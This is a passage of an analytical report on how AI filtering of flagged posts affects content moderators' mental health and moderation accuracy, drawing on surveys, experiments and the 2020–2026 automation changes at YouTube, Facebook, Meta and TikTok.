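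| Gauthier and colleagues, international | 166, recruited through contractors | 26% probable PTSD, 48% probable depression |
| Gauthier and colleagues, United States | 19 around Seattle | 26% probable PTSD, 42% probable depression |

The African rate is the highest even though its cut-off is stricter. The first two surveys count everyone above the "mild" band, while Abdelkadir and colleagues put "moderate" scores in a separate, lower band. The average score was 21.9 in the African survey and 10.7 at Spence and DeMarco's company.

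Some of that gap comes from who answered. All the African moderators who had worked for Meta had left the job, and 78% of them scored above 20. The researchers also recruited through moderators' online groups, where people harmed by the work may have been keener to take part. The 44 current TikTok moderators make a fairer comparison with Spence and DeMarco's sample. They averaged 17.2, which is still much higher, and 32% scored above 20. The paper gives a rate of 47% for all TikTok moderators, but its breakdown shows that this is the rate among former ones. The rate for current and former moderators together works out at 38%.

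Questionnaires also identify many more cases than clinicians do. Five of the 19 American moderators had scores that suggested PTSD, but only one met the criteria when trained interviewers assessed all 19. The evidence for depression was stronger. Three of the 19 had a current mood disorder, compared with none of 26 data labellers and technical support workers in the same area. On the questionnaires, however, the two groups did not differ significantly, and 31% of the comparison group passed the cut-off for depression. A survey rate of 26% therefore indicates how many moderators need a proper assessment for PTSD, not how many have it.

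Averages can also hide severe cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) spoke to around 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries, and several said they had attempted suicide.

### Whether distress rises with the amount seen

At Spence and DeMarco's company, moderators who saw distressing content daily had an average CORE-10 distress score of 16.9, after adjustment for age, sex, location and time in the job. Those who saw it weekly or monthly averaged 12.7, and those who saw it less often averaged 12.3. Secondary trauma, or trauma symptoms from witnessing other people's suffering, followed the same pattern, with only the daily group scoring noticeably higher. Still, 16 of the 46 moderators who saw distressing content daily had healthy or low distress scores.

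Abdelkadir and colleagues measured exposure on a seven-step scale, from rarely to several times a day. Each step up was associated with a distress score 0.9 points higher, or about 5.4 points across the whole scale. They fitted the same increase for every step, so their analysis could not have shown a jump in distress at daily exposure.

Gauthier and colleagues instead asked participants how many hours a day they spent on distressing material, and found no significant link with PTSD or depression. But most participants spent about four hours or less, perhaps because employers limit it. The hours varied too little for the study to show whether eight hours a day would be worse than three.

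None of these surveys measured how many distressing posts moderators saw. If a filter cut a moderator's distressing posts from 50 a day to 18, as in the invented example without staff cuts, the moderator would tick "daily" both before and after. If the jump at daily exposure is causal, a filter would help more by giving moderators whole days without such material than by reducing how much they see each day.

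Flags can collect graphic posts into one queue, which lets a platform decide how to divide them among moderators. If the queue needs five people from a team of 25, the platform could appoint five specialists or rotate the whole team, with each person working on it one day a week. Based on Spence and DeMarco's survey averages, the specialists would have a distress score of 16.9 and everyone else 12.3, for a team average of 13.2. With rotation, everyone would score about 12.7. Rotation would lower the team average only slightly, but nobody would have the specialists' level of distress. This calculation assumes that exposure caused the differences in the survey, which may not be true.

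### Why a single survey can't show cause

All these figures come from asking people about their exposure and mental health at the same time. A moderator who is already depressed may find more posts distressing and remember more of them. Moderators who review the worst material may also have the hardest quotas or the least secure contracts.

Surveys of current staff can also understate harm because they leave out people who quit. Suppose 100 moderators work on a violent queue and 40 become seriously distressed, of whom 20 leave. Another 100 work on a mild queue, where 25 become distressed and nobody leaves. A survey of current staff would show 25% distressed in both groups (20 of 80 and 25 of 100), even though 40% of those who worked on the violent queue became distressed.

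Former TikTok moderators in Africa did score higher than current ones (21.1 compared with 17.2). Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret this as lasting trauma, but distressed people may also have been more likely to leave. Life after the job also matters. After adjustment for exposure and other factors, former moderators who had found other work scored 4.1 points lower than those who had not. That difference is as large as the one associated with four or five steps on the exposure scale.

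Following people over time helps with some of these problems. Gauthier and colleagues assessed their American participants again after three months. Neither hours of distressing content nor workplace culture at the start predicted PTSD or depression scores at the end. Negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser" did, along with stress and a habit of avoiding problems. But such thoughts are close to symptoms of depression, so this result partly means that depressed people stayed depressed. The sample was also small, and nobody had assessed the moderators before they took the job.

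### Pace and the loss of easy posts

In Spence and colleagues' survey, daily exposure was associated with more distress, but the link was no longer significant once they accounted for whether moderators talked to colleagues about difficult content, got feedback on how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. Spence and colleagues conclude that a good working environment protects people from the content. Their model didn't test this directly, because it simply added the factors together and didn't check whether exposure matters less for people with support. A heavy queue may also leave less time for colleagues and breaks, in which case part of the harm from a heavy workload comes from its effect on working conditions.

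Flags can unintentionally affect moderators' breaks. One TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that managers tracked the share of time each person spent using the system. If he finished his 20 videos before the hour was up, he had to keep refreshing an empty queue to stop his figures from falling. A filter that shortened his queue would have made him spend more time doing this. Another moderator said he couldn't watch football or music on YouTube to recover during breaks because the company blocked the site.

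When there are always more posts waiting, a filter that removes the easy ones leaves moderators with a larger share of difficult ones. Easy posts, such as harmless holiday photos, take a few seconds and little effort to review, so a run of them may give moderators a short rest. No study described here measured this, but there is some evidence on how moderators experience the remaining posts. TaskUs, an outsourcing company that sells moderation services, interviewed 34 of its own moderators in the Philippines and the United States and surveyed 166 support staff. Participants said that harassment, political disputes and attacks on religion or race caused less immediate distress than violence or child abuse. But they said the rules for such material were vaguer, each decision took longer and moderators struggled to meet their targets. Some moderators preferred graphic content because it was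 easier to judge.

A filter that handles the obvious cases and leaves moderators the doubtful ones may reduce shock but increase strain. TaskUs reports that most of its moderators felt more overwhelmed by workflow issues, such as abrupt changes in procedure, than by graphic content.

The company also says that its moderators "did not report significant negative impacts" from graphic content, and credits its wellness programme. It has an interest in this conclusion because it sells moderation to platforms. It also employs the people it interviewed, who may not have wanted to tell their employer that the job was harming them. It did not compare them with moderators outside the programme. In the same account, the company says everyone agreed that severe content was distressing, particularly at first. The findings about ambiguity and time pressure are more credible because they are less favourable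 to the company.

### Choosing a queue and knowing what is in it

Abdelkadir and colleagues also interviewed 15 of the African moderators, and several wanted AI to do more. They suggested it sort posts into categories such as suicide, violence and accidents, and tell them what was coming so that they could prepare. One thought machines should handle some posts without human review. Another proposed sending the most dangerous queue to a few people with longer breaks. They found a tool that greyed out parts of images less useful, because it could hide the violation they were supposed to find.

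Experiments on warnings give little reason to expect a label alone to help much. Instagram's warning screens made people anxious beforehand without softening their reactions (see the section on exposure). A moderator who knows that the next hour will be about suicide may prepare for it or may dread it. The label would be more useful if moderators could choose what to review and when. For example, someone who has recently lost a relative could swap queues for a month, or a moderator could put off a violent video until after lunch. This works only if declining a queue doesn't cost them money. A bonus that depends on speed would push people towards whichever queue was quickest, however much it upset them.

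### Support, secrecy and job security

Concerns about the confidentiality of company counselling were as strongly linked to distress as daily exposure was. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators with these concerns averaged 16.9 on the CORE-10, compared with 11.8 for those without. The concerns may add to distress, or distressed people may have more reason to worry about who finds out. The African moderators described counsellors telling managers what moderators had said in counselling. One moderator calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 people a day when more than 200 were on shift.

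Software that routes flagged posts could make this better or worse. It already records how long each decision takes, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest using signs such as slower reactions to tell moderators when they need a break, without letting the employer see whose data it is. If managers could see that, a tool meant to detect exhaustion would also become a way to monitor performance. A safer use would be to tell moderators roughly how many people they had spared from seeing a post, which a platform could estimate if it predicts how many views posts will get. This might give moderators some of the recognition that went with lower distress in Spence and colleagues' survey.

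Secrecy is harder to reduce with flags. Non-disclosure agreements stopped the African moderators from describing their work to friends and family, and those who reviewed sexual content feared that people would judge them for watching it. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators who had discussed their job with more people had lower PTSD and depression scores, but the American sample had no such link. Flags might add to isolation if moderators relied on automated explanations instead of asking a colleague about a difficult post.

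Low pay and insecurity limit what moderators can do about any of this. The African moderators often couldn't afford an outside therapist. Many had moved countries for the job, and some were living in Kenya on expired work permits, which left them afraid of the police and unable to visit home. In India, according to the University of Queensland, moderators rarely complain because jobs are scarce. A better classifier adds to this insecurity because it may replace the moderators whose decisions help to train it.

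Less disturbing work isn't always better for wellbeing either. At Spence and DeMarco's company, half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved since the move. This may be partly because the company gave its moderators a more specialised wellbeing service.

Job losses also complicate the protective argument. In the invented example, cutting the team from 100 to 25 raises each remaining moderator's exposure by 44%, but 75 people no longer see any violating posts. If most of the harm comes from being in the job, the benefit to those 75 could outweigh the extra harm to the 25 who stay. That benefit depends partly on whether the 75 find other work, because distress was much higher among former moderators without a job.

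### Protection that leaves the post unchanged

Moderators who have to see the material might still learn to see it differently. Guides for journalists recommend imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. *No evidence of protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 202 crowdworkers, using much the same 32-picture task as the earlier experiments on blur. The researchers randomly assigned 100 of them to imagine the glass and reminded them three times during the task.

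| | No instruction | Imagined glass |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before and after (6–24) | 9.1, then 14.3 | 9.4, then 14.2 |
| Negative mood before and after (10–50) | 12.1, then 17.5 | 12.6, then 17.7 |
| Intrusive memories in five minutes | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Vividness of those memories (1–7) | 5.6 | 4.8 |

Imagining the glass made no significant difference to anxiety, mood or the number of intrusive memories. The memories were less vivid and less unwanted, but not significantly less distressing. These ratings of the memories are weaker evidence because they come only from people who had at least one intrusive memory.

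The instruction may have failed because it didn't make the pictures seem further away. One participant said they already felt safe because everything was on a computer. Among people who imagined the glass, the 40 who called it helpful became more anxious during the task than the other 60. Perhaps the people most upset by the pictures were also the most eager to believe that something was helping. As with blur, people's opinions of the technique were a poor guide to whether it worked.

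The experiment does show that such pictures affect people quickly, since anxiety rose by about five points in a single session. But everyone saw the same number of pictures, so the experiment can't show whether seeing 16 would have done half the harm.

*Awe Versus Aww* (Cook, Cai and Wohn, 2022) tested whether pictures of baby animals or spectacular landscapes could improve moderators' breaks. More than 300 people with moderation experience judged 200 invented text posts and saw the pictures during some of their breaks. McDonough and colleagues report that the pictures increased stress and emotional distress. A possible reason is compassion fatigue, in which people who have absorbed too much of others' suffering become more vulnerable to it, so even a picture of a helpless animal may upset them. Cook and colleagues describe the result more mildly, writing that accumulated negative emotion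 probably cancelled most of the benefit. Both accounts are evidence against adding such pictures to breaks, but they don't show that breaks themselves are unhelpful.

Longer programmes have not clearly done better. In a 2022 study of a three-month resilience programme for moderators (Steiger and colleagues, cited by McDonough and colleagues), burnout and secondary trauma stayed about the same and resilience fell slightly. The programme could still have helped if burnout and trauma would otherwise have got worse.

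The evidence is mixed on whether moderators get used to the work. TaskUs says that its moderators adapt within four weeks, but Cook and colleagues found stronger negative reactions in people who had been moderating for longer. In Africa, longer service was associated with lower wellbeing but not with significantly more distress, while Spence and colleagues found no link between length of service and either measure. Some people probably adapt while others get worse and leave, so the average would depend on when researchers measure it. Platforms can't assume that experienced moderators are the safest to assign to graphic content.

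### Coming to believe false claims

Moderation can also change what moderators believe. Those who review misinformation see the same claims repeatedly, which puts them at particular risk of the illusory truth effect, in which familiar claims seem truer. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested this with 199 employees of a moderation company, mostly in India and the Philippines. Seeing false claims at work increased the moderators' later belief in them by 7.1%.

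The researchers then asked people to think about accuracy when they first saw a claim. This eliminated the effect in samples of the general public in both countries and in a separate group of 239 moderators.

A filter that sends moderators mostly suspected misinformation could strengthen the effect by concentrating false claims in the queue. But flags could also weaken it if software grouped copies of the same claim so that one decision covered them all, because moderators would see each claim less often. The review screen could also ask whether a claim is accurate before asking which rule it breaks. The accuracy question would add a few seconds per post, but unlike the imagined glass, it has worked in an experiment with professional moderators.

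### The missing field trial

We found no published study that tracks moderators' mental health from before a platform introduces AI triage until well afterwards. The surveys compare different people at a single point in time, and the experiments last about an hour. TikTok's claim that automation benefits moderators by giving them less to review is therefore inferred from workload rather than measured.

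A good trial would have to separate the effect of seeing less from the effect of working differently. It could randomly assign whole teams to four arrangements:

1. The existing queue and the existing targets.
2. A better filter, with the company free to fill the saved time with more posts.
3. The same filter, with a daily limit on disturbing posts and the saved time given to breaks.
4. The existing queue with the same extra breaks.

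Comparing the first two arrangements would show what happens when a company only installs the filter. Comparing the second and third would show how much depends on what managers do next, and comparing the third and fourth would show whether reduced exposure has any benefit beyond that of rest. Platforms often introduce software in stages, so they could assign the order at random and give every team the best arrangement at the end.

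The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 15.7 × *σ*² / *δ*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores and *δ* the smallest difference worth detecting. The factor of 15.7 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% threshold. Spence and DeMarco's CORE-10 scores had a standard deviation of 7.2. To detect a difference of two points, about half the gap between daily and weekly exposure, each group would need about 204 people. Teammates resemble one another because they share a manager and a queue. With teams of 20 and a modest correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the number rises to about 400. If 30% of participants drop out, it rises to nearly 570, or about 2,300 moderators in all four groups. That is a large trial, but Meta alone has several times as many reviewers.

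The main outcome could be the monthly CORE-10 score, with clinical interviews for a random subsample because questionnaires overstate PTSD. Moderators could also keep a diary of intrusive memories for one week every few months. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) warns that researchers still struggle to measure reviewers' mental health well enough to evaluate workplace improvements. It draws on 143 papers that validate measures in related occupations, which would help researchers choose the remaining measures. The software would need to log the number, severity and duration of disturbing posts for each person, because otherwise a null result could mean that exposure never fell. Researchers should also record accuracy, targets, pay and sick leave.

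The trial should last at least a year and include new recruits whom researchers assess before their first shift. With turnover as high as in Airbnb's outsourced teams, many participants would leave before the end. Researchers would have to keep following them for another six to twelve months, including anyone who lost their job because of the filter, or the results would miss the most distressed people. An independent university should hold the answers and keep them from the employer, because moderators who fear that a counsellor will report them to management are unlikely to be frank in a company questionnaire.

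## Platform deployments: where gains and failures have appeared

Without such a trial, the closest thing to field evidence comes from platforms that changed how much review they left to people. These platforms report removals, appeals and reinstatements (posts they put back), but rarely what moderators saw or how moderators felt. They also choose what to publish, so it matters who measured each figure and what they compared it with.

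### Reviewers go home in spring 2020

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent reviewers home because of the pandemic and relied more on software. YouTube's software normally passes suspicious videos to reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company now let software remove suspicious videos directly, knowing that some of them broke no rule. It accepted these errors because removing only what the remaining reviewers had time to check would have left more violations online. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted even lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

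TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the number of removals, and MyJoyOnline gives the number of appeals. The last row is the number of appeals multiplied by YouTube's success rates.

| YouTube | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 3.0 | 2.9 |
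| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos put back on appeal | about 41,000 | about 163,000 |

YouTube's removals doubled, but the number of videos it put back almost quadrupled, so the share of removals reversed rose from about 0.7% to 1.4%. The true share of wrong removals was probably higher in both quarters, because many users with a good case never appeal. YouTube also stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can cost users their channel, for most removals that no person had checked, so users had less reason to appeal.

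Users appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled, so a manager who tracked only the appeal rate would have missed the problem.

At Facebook, the effect depended on the type of content. The table combines figures from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) and Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

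| Posts that the company acted on | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 0.8 million | 3.2 million | 6.5 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 0.28 million | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 0.48 million | 1.0 million |

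Facebook acted on more hate speech when reviewers left, and the amount stayed high as some of them returned. Better detection probably explains most of the rise, since Facebook had just extended its automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved it in English. Instagram's actions on suicide and self-injury content fell by 79% and then recovered, which is consistent with reviewers leaving and some of them returning.

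According to Rosen (2020) in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, human reviewers mattered so much for this material because their decisions also helped improve the software that removes identical and near-identical copies. One missing human decision could therefore leave many copies online.

On Facebook itself, action on suicide and self-injury posts roughly halved, from 1.7 million to 911,000. But Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) puts the figure for the last quarter of 2019 at 5 million. Most of the fall therefore came in a quarter when reviewers were still working for most of the time, so something other than their absence must have contributed.

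Nobody outside Facebook can tell how accurate the extra hate speech decisions were. The company couldn't always offer appeals, and it first published the worldwide prevalence of hate speech in the third quarter, so there was no earlier figure for comparison. Lockdowns also changed what people posted and how much time they spent online, which affects every comparison between these quarters.

Neither company reported how the change affected moderators. Facebook said it reserved the most sensitive areas, including suicide and child nudity, for its reduced review staff. Automation took over much of the other work, so the remaining reviewers probably had a more disturbing queue than before.

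### Meta's change in 2026

Meta spent much of 2025 reducing automation. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* quotes its January 2025 explanation that scanning automatically for every violation had caused too many mistakes. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that US enforcement mistakes had fallen by more than 75%. But removing fewer posts also reduces the number removed by mistake. Social Media Today reports that Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment fell by 20%, which left more of it for users to find and report.

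In March 2026 the company announced a new expansion of automation, this time with language models. Meta (2026) reported these results from early tests:

- The systems caught twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- They stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.
- User reports of the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%.
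- Views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

Only the first result compares the systems with moderators on both violations caught and mistakes made, but it doesn't show whether the systems judged the same posts better than people or caught more because they could examine posts that never reached a reviewer. The number of scam attempts means little without knowing how many the systems missed, and the fall in celebrity reports depends partly on how often users report.

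Meta said it would rely less on outside vendors, which according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) have included Accenture. It promised to introduce each AI system only after that system consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still have a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

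By June, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned for them to handle 90% of requests by the end of the year, but only for certain types of content. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) omits that limit, and its title presents the figure as a share of staff rather than tasks.

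Sources told the Financial Times the plan would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denied that cost was the reason and pointed to quality. It also rejected insiders' complaints that the rollout was too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that the company had too few measures of the models' performance.

By November, Meta employees were telling the Guardian about "skeleton teams". According to Dupré, one employee tried to raise a problem with other teams and found that some no longer existed. Employees said that the AI missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected, even users who knew someone at the company.

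The size of the cuts is uncertain. Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, whereas bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds. These accounts come from a few insiders, who can describe failures they have seen but not how common those failures are across billions of posts.

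The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The increase is consistent with the employees' complaints, but the group can count only the cases it hears about, and it may be hearing about more of them because it has become better known. Restrictions also surged around political events in several countries, according to bdnews24.

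Meta responded that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. It also denied political bias and said users could appeal.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves out

The percentages come without a starting error rate, so a 13% reduction could mean that mistakes fell from 100 in every 1,000 removals to 87, or from 10 to 8.7. Meta's other accuracy figures also depend heavily on what the mistakes are measured against. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported wrongly removing less than 0.1% of all content published on Facebook and Instagram. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, puts this at over 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day in total. Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, reports precision (the share of removals that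 were correct) of over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, so up to about one in eight Instagram removals was a mistake.

The total number of mistakes also depends on how many posts the system judges. Suppose people review a million posts and wrongly remove 20,000. A model with a 13% lower error rate would wrongly remove 17,400 of the same posts. But if the platform has the model review five million similar posts because it costs less, wrong removals rise to 87,000. Meta's test results and its employees' reports of more wrongful removals could therefore both be right.

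An average can also hide failures that matter a lot to the people affected. The totals in this invented example match Meta's percentages exactly.

| Invented example | People | AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on posts in English | 800 | 600 | −25% |
| Mistakes on posts in other languages | 200 | 270 | +35% |
| All mistakes | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |
| Scams found | 900 | 1,040 | +16% |
| Credible threats of violence found | 100 | 60 | −40% |
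| All violations found | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |

The AI looks better than people on both totals, although it makes more mistakes outside English and misses 40 more threats. Only figures for each language and type of violation could rule out weaknesses like these, which the totals hide.

Meta's own results suggest that performance varies by category. Its systems made over 60% fewer mistakes on sexual solicitation but only 13% fewer on average. If the tests were comparable, mistakes in some other categories must have fallen by less than 13% or increased.

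It is also unclear which model the 13% refers to. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gave the same two percentages in June and reported that Meta was replacing Google's Gemini with its own model, Muse Spark. In November, Meta attributed identical figures to its "latest tests". Either changing the model barely affected the averages, or Meta was repeating earlier results.

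The "humans" in the comparison could be a single contractor working under a quota, or several reviewers whose decisions someone checks. Pinterest's tests showed that a model can match one reviewer and still be less accurate than three. A model that is more accurate than a rushed reviewer is useful, but a platform could also improve accuracy by giving that reviewer more time.

### TikTok's automated removals

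TikTok publishes more figures than Meta on how it removes posts. It began testing automatic deletion for several types of violation in the United States in 2021, according to Axios' *TikTok introducing more automation to video removals* (2021). Tests had shown a "false positive rate" of 5%, which apparently means that one in 20 automatic removals was wrong. By December 2024, TikTok (2024) reported that over 80% of removals were automated.

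The quarterly figures come from ICT Frame's *TikTok Q2 2025 Enforcement Report*, Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* and IT-Online. The shares and the number of other removals are calculated from their totals.

| TikTok, worldwide | Videos removed | Removed by automation | Other removals | Put back, per 100 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 189.6 million | 86.5% | 25.6 million | 3.9 |
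| October–December 2025 | 175.3 million | 87.0% | 22.7 million | 4.8 |
| January–March 2026 | 184.0 million | 96.7% | 6.0 million | 4.8 |

Between the last two quarters, TikTok's removals outside the automated system fell by 74%, while the share of videos reinstated hardly changed. This is fairly good evidence that the software did not make far more mistakes than people on the decisions it took over, because reinstatements should otherwise have risen, as they did at YouTube in 2020. However, the share had already risen by about a fifth from its spring 2025 level before the big increase in automation.

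Reinstatement counts leave out mistaken removals that are upheld on appeal, so those removals are treated as correct in the quarterly figures. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* describes a video meant to encourage critical thinking, which TikTok removed for "violent and criminal behaviour". TikTok told the fact-checkers that automated systems had identified the violation. It rejected their appeal and lifted the strike only after they completed a quiz on its guidelines.

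Grover (2025), in *Create, discover, and connect on TikTok with simpler and stronger Community Guidelines*, cites steady appeal rates to reassure readers about automation. YouTube's figures for 2020 show why this is weak evidence. The share of appeals that succeed would be better evidence, especially if TikTok reported it separately for decisions made by software and by people.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation. Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025 and acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review. Later checks confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions. The 112 million must be a regional total, presumably for the EU, because TikTok removed more videos than that worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

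An error rate of 2.4% across all automated decisions would mean about 2.5 million mistakes in six months. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how TikTok chose which decisions to check. A random sample would give a fair estimate for removals, but a check of appealed cases would miss mistakes that nobody contested. Neither method would include violations that the software left online.

### Cuts to TikTok's staff

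TikTok reported to California that it had more than 40,000 trust and safety staff worldwide in late 2023. In an internal email from October 2024, obtained by TBIJ, the company proposed UK redundancies that it said would let it "further leverage advanced technology for greater accuracy, consistency, and scalability", and included a link to wellbeing resources. In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London.

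It also planned cuts in South and South-East Asia. In Germany, 50 of the company's nearly 150 moderators threatened to strike over a planned layoff, according to The Star. One moderator of Dutch videos said AI couldn't replace him because it missed regional context, such as different dialects of Flemish.

TikTok defends the cuts partly on safety grounds. Ali Law, its policy director for Northern Europe, argued that newer models understand context better. Jacobs, in *TikTok boss defends AI content moderation*, reports Law's example that older software could recognise a knife, while newer models can also tell whether someone is cooking with it or using it in a violent scene.

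Elton reports that workers who lost their jobs are contesting the cuts. Lynda Ouazar, the former moderator whose account appears at the start, describes moderators as the "front line", protecting the public from whatever gets past the software. She says she will never let her children use TikTok. She knows what reached her queue, but she could not see how much the software had already removed or compare its mistakes with her colleagues' mistakes. TikTok's totals show how much was removed but not which harms slipped through.

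### Which posts suit automation

Software has an advantage when a violation depends on many signals that a reviewer doesn't see together. Meta describes a fake shop that used the real logo of a well-known sporting goods store but had unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. In another case, someone logged in to an account from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step looks harmless to a reviewer, but together they suggest a takeover. Detecting these violations with software does little to reduce moderators' distress, since fake shops and stolen accounts are rarely disturbing to look at.

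AI can detect nudity easily, but nudity policies have exceptions. A moderator told Bloomberg that AI reliably spots people in skimpy underwear but doesn't apply an exception for anyone standing near water. It may also detect a breast without applying the policy that allows breastfeeding. Conversations are even harder for AI to judge. Moderators said software often misses grooming in text because adults who target children use innocent-sounding phrases such as "Let's party". In games, "I'm going to kill you" is usually part of play and not a real threat.

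These examples come from people whose jobs are at risk and from companies that sell moderation tools. Most date from 2025, and newer models may handle the exceptions better. Facebook's experience in 2020 is stronger evidence that removing reviewers can hurt detection of serious harm, but it involved much older software.

### Languages beyond English

Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. This is a gain for users whose languages had little or no moderation, but Meta's announcement gives no accuracy figures by language, so it doesn't show how well the systems judge posts in each one.

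The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2025) argues that platforms have disproportionately treated content about Palestine as terrorist material. If a widely used language model has the same bias, every platform that relies on it will repeat the error unless the platform corrects the model for its own use. When platforms use different reviewers and classifiers, their mistakes are less likely to coincide.

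Moderators' knowledge of a language can improve the software. Peter, a Nigerian moderator who speaks about half a dozen languages, told Bloomberg that he reported slurs the AI had missed. The system eventually began to catch some of them, including a derogatory Hausa term for marginalised groups. He concluded that his employer would soon not need him. But new slurs will be harder to catch if no Hausa speakers are left to report them.

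### Rules that change and users who adapt

Language models can follow a revised policy immediately, but new ways of evading the rules, such as new code words, are harder to handle because the policy doesn't cover them yet.

*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), by CyberWell, a nonprofit that tracks antisemitism online, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The post's text put a juice box emoji after the number six million. The emoji stands for "Jews", which sounds like "juice". CyberWell uses the post to illustrate the difficulty but did not test current models on it.

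Meta is more optimistic. It says AI is well suited to moderating drug sales and scams because offenders keep changing their tactics and its systems adapt quickly to new slang and code words. Quick adaptation is plausible when software can connect a new phrase with familiar signs, such as a suspicious payment link or a network of fake accounts, but a hateful joke may offer no such signs.

Aswad, Carozza and colleagues co-chair the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, they welcome the possible benefits of the new systems but warn that safeguards must keep pace with sudden crises. They want Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders can see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

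### Who checks the machine

Automated mistakes can spread fast because faulty software repeats the same mistake on every similar post until someone stops it, while a tired reviewer might misjudge a few dozen posts before someone notices. Meta disclosed in its report for the first half of 2026 that a bug had more than doubled its false positives for a brief period in the last quarter of 2025.

Meta also said that it had started using AI to help measure the prevalence of violations, which could make measurement cheaper and more consistent. But if the model that estimates prevalence and the model that removes posts misclassify the same joke or slur, the error won't show up in either the prevalence or the removal figures, so people need to check at least some of both models' decisions.

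Human checks on removals can be fairly cheap. The number of randomly chosen removals to check is about

*n* = 3.84 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²,

where *p* is the expected share of mistakes and *m* the margin of error at 95% confidence. With TikTok's 2.4% and a margin of half a percentage point, *n* is about 3,600. Checking that many in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 86,400 decisions. At a minute each, that is 1,440 hours, or 36 weeks of full-time work for one person. Three reviewers per post would triple the time, and separate estimates for each type of violation would multiply it again.

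Checking for missed violations takes much more work because they are so rare among the posts that stay up. If 0.3% of published posts break the rules, as in the invented filter, auditors have to read about 33,000 random posts to find 100 violations. They are also likely to overlook some, for the same reasons baggage screeners do. Reading more of the posts with middling scores would turn up more violations per hour, but the platform would have to correct for the unequal sampling when it calculates the total.

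The checks need people who know the language and have the authority to overrule the model. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its experts remain in charge of designing, training and evaluating its systems. That could still be true with a much smaller staff, but not if Meta disbanded the only team that understands a particular region.

### Harder cases for the people who stay

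The companies argue that automation spares moderators some of the worst material, and Aswad and colleagues list this among the potential benefits of Meta's plan. TikTok's figures give the argument some support. Its moderators removed 60% fewer graphic videos, and all removals outside the automated system fell by 74%. Unless TikTok cut its moderators by about three-quarters in the same three months, the average moderator removed fewer violating videos than before.

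That doesn't necessarily mean each moderator watched fewer videos. Some may now label videos for training or check removals the software has already made, and neither task would be counted among the other removals. Kevin, who moderates African videos for a TikTok contractor, said colleagues often had to review the same video. For one that showed a person hitting another with a weapon, the reviewer had to answer questions about the speed of the blow, the injury and the blood. Work like this could improve the software while keeping a moderator's attention on the most distressing details.

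ECNL questions whether language models will improve moderators' working conditions at all, arguing that the ultimate aim is to replace moderators and cut costs. A company with that aim can still benefit moderators by reducing their exposure to harmful content, but it is less likely to spend the savings on shorter shifts or better support for those who stay.

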